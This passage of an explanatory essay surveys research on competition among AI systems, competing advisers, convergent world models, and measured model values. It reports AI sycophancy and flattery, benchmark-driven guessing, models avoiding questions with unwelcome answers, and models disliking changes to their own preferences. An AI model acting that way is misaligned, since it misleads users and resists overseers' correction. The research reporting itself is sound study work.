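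Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more, and found that the result depended on population size. Suppose p is 0.9 and five players pay 20 each, while the sixth skips the last round and pays 18. The pool reaches only 118, so on average the sixth player keeps 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 and the others each keep 0.1 × 20 = 2. If these six are the whole population, selection favours the player who paid less.

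If a population of 30 includes one such player and is split randomly into groups of six, that player still averages 2.2. Each of the others has a 5/29 chance of being in its group and otherwise keeps 20, for an average of about 16.9, so selection now favours paying the full share. Huynh and colleagues found the same reversal with the real models. Selection favoured the model that paid least when the population was a single group, but favoured a model that paid exactly its share when the population was larger and the risk was moderate or high.

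### Competing advisers

Competition between AIs might also serve people whose values none of the AIs share. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that this can happen when a user has several AI advisers with different biases. One version of their theorem has four conditions:

- Some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions, plus a constant, is always within a distance ε of the user's own. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.
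- All the advisers have the same information, and each commits in advance to a way of answering, as a company does when it releases a model.
- The user knows how well each adviser would serve her, chooses the best one and makes the best use of its advice.
- The advisers are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could get more of what it wants by changing only its own way of answering.

The user then does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. In another version, she can consult all the advisers, provided a perfectly aligned one could tell her the best action.

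Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers belong to drug companies. Suppose half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the right drug is worth 1 to a patient and the wrong one 0. Each adviser's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.8 if the doctor prescribes its own firm's drug or minus 0.8 if the doctor prescribes the other. The two biases cancel, so the average of the advisers' utilities is exactly the patient's benefit, and ε is zero.

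| Adviser the doctor uses | Patients' average benefit | A's adviser gets | B's adviser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, which always recommends A | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| B's, which wrongly recommends B to half of those who need A | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| A's, which wrongly recommends A to a fifth of those who need B | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Either, if it is always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A's adviser always recommends A, B's adviser can attract the doctor with slightly better advice and still sell more of its own drug. A's adviser can then win the doctor back with even more accurate advice. This continues until the advice is always right, much as two shops might undercut each other until neither can lower its price.

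The proof uses the same idea. Suppose the advisers have settled on advice that is worse for the user than perfectly aligned advice. If any one of them switched to aligned advice, the user would choose it and gain. Her utility is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one adviser would also gain and would therefore have a reason to switch. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium. The allowance of 2ε covers the difference between this average and the user's actual utility.

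The theorem guarantees nothing if all the advisers share a bias. Suppose half of the patients need no drug, and both advisers gain 1.5 from any prescription, whichever firm makes the drug. An adviser that recommends a drug for everyone gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, while one that is always right gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Neither will switch to honest advice, no matter how many advisers with the same bias enter the market. In the simulations in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition reliably helped the user when the weighted-average condition held, but not always when it failed.

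Collina and colleagues hope that a variety of AIs will make the condition easier to meet. If developers all aim at the user's values and make independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, the researchers' formula shows that 415 AIs are enough for a 95% chance of getting within 0.1 of the user's utility. Fewer may be enough if the AIs can be weighted unequally. In one experiment, the researchers gave a single model 100 different prompts and had it rate films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted combination of these sets of ratings had about 70% less error than the best single set, while a simple average had more. These results show that useful combinations exist, but not that real companies' biases are varied enough to cancel out.

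Advisers with opposite aims can also fail to reveal the truth if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues imagine a judge who receives a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. If the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer makes half of the guilty cases look the same as the innocent ones, which is the most the lawyer can include while still winning an acquittal in all of these cases. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone. If each lawyer responds to the other, the judge learns the truth and receives 2.

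El and Zou's models also competed to be chosen, but they became less truthful because their audience judged messages by their appeal and could not check them. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, the user knows which adviser would serve her best. Real users are somewhere in between, and the paper acknowledges that its assumptions about the user's knowledge and the advisers' equilibrium are demanding.

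Even when the theorem applies, competition changes what the advisers recommend but not their goals. If B's adviser left the market, A's adviser could go back to recommending A for everyone, which would lower the patients' average benefit to 0.5 again.

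## Do AI systems converge on one picture of the world, or on one set of values?

Two advisers who work for rival drug companies can recommend the same drug, because both know that it works and their client would leave if they lied. If this pattern is general, capable AI systems should come to make the same predictions while still having different values. A theorem supports the claim that their predictions would converge. Evidence about real language models is harder to interpret, because leading models resemble one another in their apparent preferences as well as in how they represent the world.

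### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a goal and then acts. A world model here is a set of estimates of what each action leads to in each situation, for instance that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. The paper proves that if the agent is good enough at enough goals, its choices reveal these estimates, even if nobody built them into it.

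The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must always know which one it is in. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states must never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, is how far it may fall short of a perfect agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one on every goal up to depth n.

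The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the agent has to push a door ten times and can succeed either if the door opens more than six times or if it opens six times or fewer. Its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If each push has a 0.7 probability of opening the door, there is a 65% chance that it opens more than six times, so a perfect agent chooses that outcome. When the cut-off rises to seven, "seven or fewer" has a 62% chance, and the agent switches. Where it switches shows that the probability is close to 0.7, and more pushes would give a finer estimate.

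If the true probability of a result is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table shows this limit for a result that happens half the time:

| Depth of goals | Perfect agent | Succeeds half as often | Succeeds a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Long plans can make up for frequent failure. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the highest possible success rate at depth 501 has the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 51.

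The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the limit on the error for a perfect agent at depth 501 is 0.002, twice the true probability, so the agent might not have learned that the event is possible. KataGo had a similar gap in its knowledge of Go because ring-shaped groups rarely appeared in its training.

An agent that cares only about the next state needs no world model. To open a door in one step, it has to know which of two handles is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

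They also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because every agent failed completely at some goals. These tests used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to those that can handle only simpler combinations of goals.

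None of this restricts what an agent wants, because the theorem takes the goal as given. The same agent could use the same knowledge of how a machine works to mend it or wreck it on request. To recover the agent's beliefs, an observer also has to know its goal. Ana and Ben both refused the berries, and an observer who didn't know how much each minded poison could not have told their beliefs apart.

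The theorem is a stricter version of the argument that an animal with many goals needs accurate eyes. It implies that competition will produce accurate world models if it rewards agents for reaching many different goals that take several steps. It doesn't guarantee this for a contest over one short task. It also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

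### Do models represent the world alike?

If capable agents all need a model of the same world, their models might be similar internally. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. These numbers differ between networks, so researchers compare the relationships between representations within each network. If two networks both place "robin" nearer to "sparrow" than to "spanner", their representations are similar in that respect.

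Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in design and training data, or when one processes text and another images. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that tests on many models seemed to support this hypothesis.

Part of the apparent similarity between networks came from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues identify two problems. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which can raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match between any two layers, one from each network. Suppose each comparison has a 1% chance of a misleadingly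 high score, and the comparisons are independent. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, which gives a 76% chance of at least one misleading score. With 32 layers each, at least one is almost certain.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and comparing the real scores with the shuffled ones. After this correction, the growth in the overall similarity of representations largely disappeared, but larger models still matched more closely on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

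Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real effect, because it adjusts for taking the best match over all the layers. It is therefore still unclear whether whole representations converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt about convergence in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so their shared design accounts for much of the similarity. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in the layers that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

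Models can also agree about neighbours without agreeing about probabilities. Two models could both place robins next to sparrows and still disagree about how many robins survive the winter. They could also agree and both be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models may share accidental correlations. Researchers could test more directly for a common picture of the world by asking many models for the probability of the same future events, then checking whether their forecasts move closer to one another and to what happens.

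### Guessing, flattery and forecasts

Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a text, which rewards accurate probabilities. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, and the average extra penalty for giving the wrong probabilities equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the model's.

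Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually rewards things other than accurate prediction. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before post-training, and that the match was clearly worse afterwards. GPT-4 is old now, and different post-training could have a different effect.

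Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one answers "I don't know" to the other 400, it scores 600. If the other guesses, it scores 640 on average and gives about 360 wrong answers. If developers keep the model with the higher score, they will select the one that guesses.

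Both models have the same beliefs here, including accurate beliefs about how little they know. The test selects for a willingness to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the deduction. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. The guesser would then score 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, and the honest model would still score 600.

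Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, arises when models are rewarded for approval. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened its other safeguards against flattery. A model that flatters users may still have accurate beliefs about the topic. It also needs accurate beliefs about the user, just as a model that gains the approval of mistaken testers needs accurate beliefs about the testers.

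A less obvious form of flattery is avoiding questions with unwelcome answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and then answer it. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The average effect was 310 points on the chess Elo scale, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model with this preference could give only accurate answers and still leave its users with false beliefs.

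Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because they score forecasts against what actually happens. If a model's estimate of an event's probability is 0.3, submitting that number gives it an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while submitting 0.9 would give it 0.57. AI systems were already doing well on such tests in October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its comparison, and 0.081 for a group of exceptionally good human forecasters.

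Whether competition favours accurate forecasts depends on the rules of the contest. Suppose ten forecasters honestly put an event at 0.6, and only the one with the best score wins a prize. An eleventh who also says 0.6 will tie with the others and get 1/11 of the prize. By saying 1 instead, the eleventh wins the whole prize 60% of the time. A contest that keeps only the winner of each round would therefore favour exaggeration, while one that adds up scores over many rounds favours honest probabilities.

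### What do models prefer?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, giving each event an average utility and some random variation, so that a model usually but not always picks the event with the higher average. If two averages are 1 apart and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the higher one 84% of the time.

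More capable models fitted this scheme better and had fewer preference cycles like the one that cost Finn his pennies. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The utilities of more capable models also grew more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues call "utility convergence". They suspect overlapping training data causes it.

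Consistency alone would not make models alike, since agents with opposite goals can be equally consistent. Some of the preferences that larger models share might be instrumental. These models tended to dislike futures in which their own preferences had changed, as Omohundro would expect of agents with almost any goal. But they also disliked gaining power by force, which his argument would not suggest.

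Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. But rewording the question made the model's preferences between nationalities much weaker, and letting models reason before they answer brings these exchange rates between lives much closer to one for one.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test of consistency. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers a mild improvement in someone's health to a new park should also prefer a complete cure to the park. Each model compared 100 of these seven-version sets with 30 other statements. It passed a comparison only if improving the version never made the model less likely to choose it over the other statement.

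| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models did worse than the middle one, so consistency did not always increase with capability. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. A model can rank a fixed list of events without cycles in its preferences and still fail this test by not applying the same values when the events change slightly.

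Stated preferences may also have little effect on what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found preferences as consistent as those in the earlier study, then used them as rewards. They asked seven models for essays, translations and other pieces of writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece was the best. Judges who didn't know about the promise then compared the pieces. Those written for the outcome the model liked won 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, while those written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8%.

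In the same experiment, one value did affect the writing. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models wrote worse, and their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached. Developers train models to avoid harm but probably haven't trained them to rank religions or animal species. Selection can act on an aversion to harm that lowers the quality of a model's work, but not on a ranking that never changes what the model does.

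### How alike are their values?

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit. Each possible reply reflected one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or kindness. The models chose these values in almost identical proportions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. Among 47 people who answered some of the same questions, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

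The contrast is less striking than it looks. The people's average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average choices. So each model may behave like an average person, and averages differ less than individuals do. People's answers were also noisy. Each person answered about 107 questions, compared with 15,000 for most of the models, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

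Models agree less when they have to act. Wang and colleagues measured how similarly models ranked ten types of question, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The typical figure was 0.79. When the models chose between tasks from different industries, it fell to 0.5–0.6, and for some pairs of models it was close to zero. Given free time to write, the models produced very similar essays, 84% of them in a contemplative tone. But when they also had a computer and web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

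Models' judgements of what matters in a text have also grown more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that models pick out from 120 web documents with those readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.04 between two readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. Agreement between models and readers rose too, but only to the level found between two readers.

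Direct questions about people and countries may reveal more differences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* tests six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model chooses between two prominent people, companies or countries, answering questions such as whom it would rather work for, whose growing influence it would welcome and whom it trusts to do the right thing. The dashboard uses these choices to rank the options on the Elo scale. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, found "clear differences in who AIs favor". They switched off the models' reasoning and asked each question once in each order, so the results may show first reactions rather than settled judgements.

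*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a small exploratory test in which models mostly agreed about the long-term future. Many were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans. The models disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development.

### Data, developers or competition?

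Models could have similar values because they learned from the same texts, because their developers wanted the same things, or because competition removed the models that differed. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), leading models share training text from the same large collections of web pages, similar network designs, the task of predicting the next token, and overlapping post-training methods.

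There is good evidence that training data affects a model's values. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which *The Economist* gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey. Most models' answers were more secular and put more weight on personal freedom than those of people in almost any country. But the answers from Talkie, a model trained only on texts written before 1931, rated God as extremely important and described the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". A company's wish to please modern customers can't explain those answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, which also suggests that training data can influence a model's values more than its developer's nationality does.

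Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced one kind of convergence to pretraining. They took a model with no post-training and taught it to answer requests for metaphors, without showing it any metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. It soon settled on a favourite for most of these subjects, such as a river for time. Adding a single example that compared time to a river strengthened that preference. A single example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted the comparison only after five to seven copies. Post-training mostly revealed and amplified habits the model already had.

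The design used to study metaphors would also work for values. Researchers could take a model before post-training, train it only to answer questions, and see whether its answers already show a preference against coercion or tedious work. Wang and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had no access to the original versions of their models.

Developers' choices explain some of the differences. In *The Economist*'s test, Grok was much more favourable to religion than other models and mostly agreed that very rich people deserve their success, while DeepSeek's model disagreed. Models also split over whether Taiwan is an independent country, and the Chinese model strongly disagreed that it is. Developers' choices could also make models more alike, since most companies train their models to be helpful and to avoid harm. Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement they found to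 this training, but they didn't test models without it. Anthropic compares the values its own models express, partly to link the differences to decisions about how it trained each model's character.

The evidence for competition is the weakest of the three. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid long tedious tasks more than long creative ones, and that this tendency is stronger in more capable models. Customers often want AI to do tedious work, so competition should have discouraged this tendency if it shaped models' values in detail. Perhaps the effect is too small for customers to notice. Other shared values, such as an aversion to harm, could help a model sell, but developers might have chosen them even without competition.

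Competition can also work through developers, as when a company copies a rival's friendly manner because customers like it. Selection can make models more alike without changing any of them. Suppose a company makes many versions of a model, their friendliness follows a bell curve, and it releases only the friendliest tenth. The released versions will vary about 41% as much in friendliness as the full set. Their interest in astronomy will vary as much as in the full set if it is unrelated to friendliness or sales.

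The three explanations predict different patterns. If data is the main cause, models from different companies should already be alike before post-training, and models that learned from different texts should differ even after the same post-training. If developers' choices are the main cause, copies of one model should become less alike when different companies train them further.

To detect the effect of competition, researchers would need to study the versions that failed as well as those that succeeded. They could measure the values of many versions before release, then see which ones companies kept and customers paid for. A group of versions kept at random would serve as a control, like the neutral condition in the simulated market for arithmetic. If the successful versions were more alike in friendliness than the random group, but no more alike in their interest in astronomy, selection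 would be the likely cause. If both groups were equally alike in everything, the similarity must have arisen before companies and customers chose among them.
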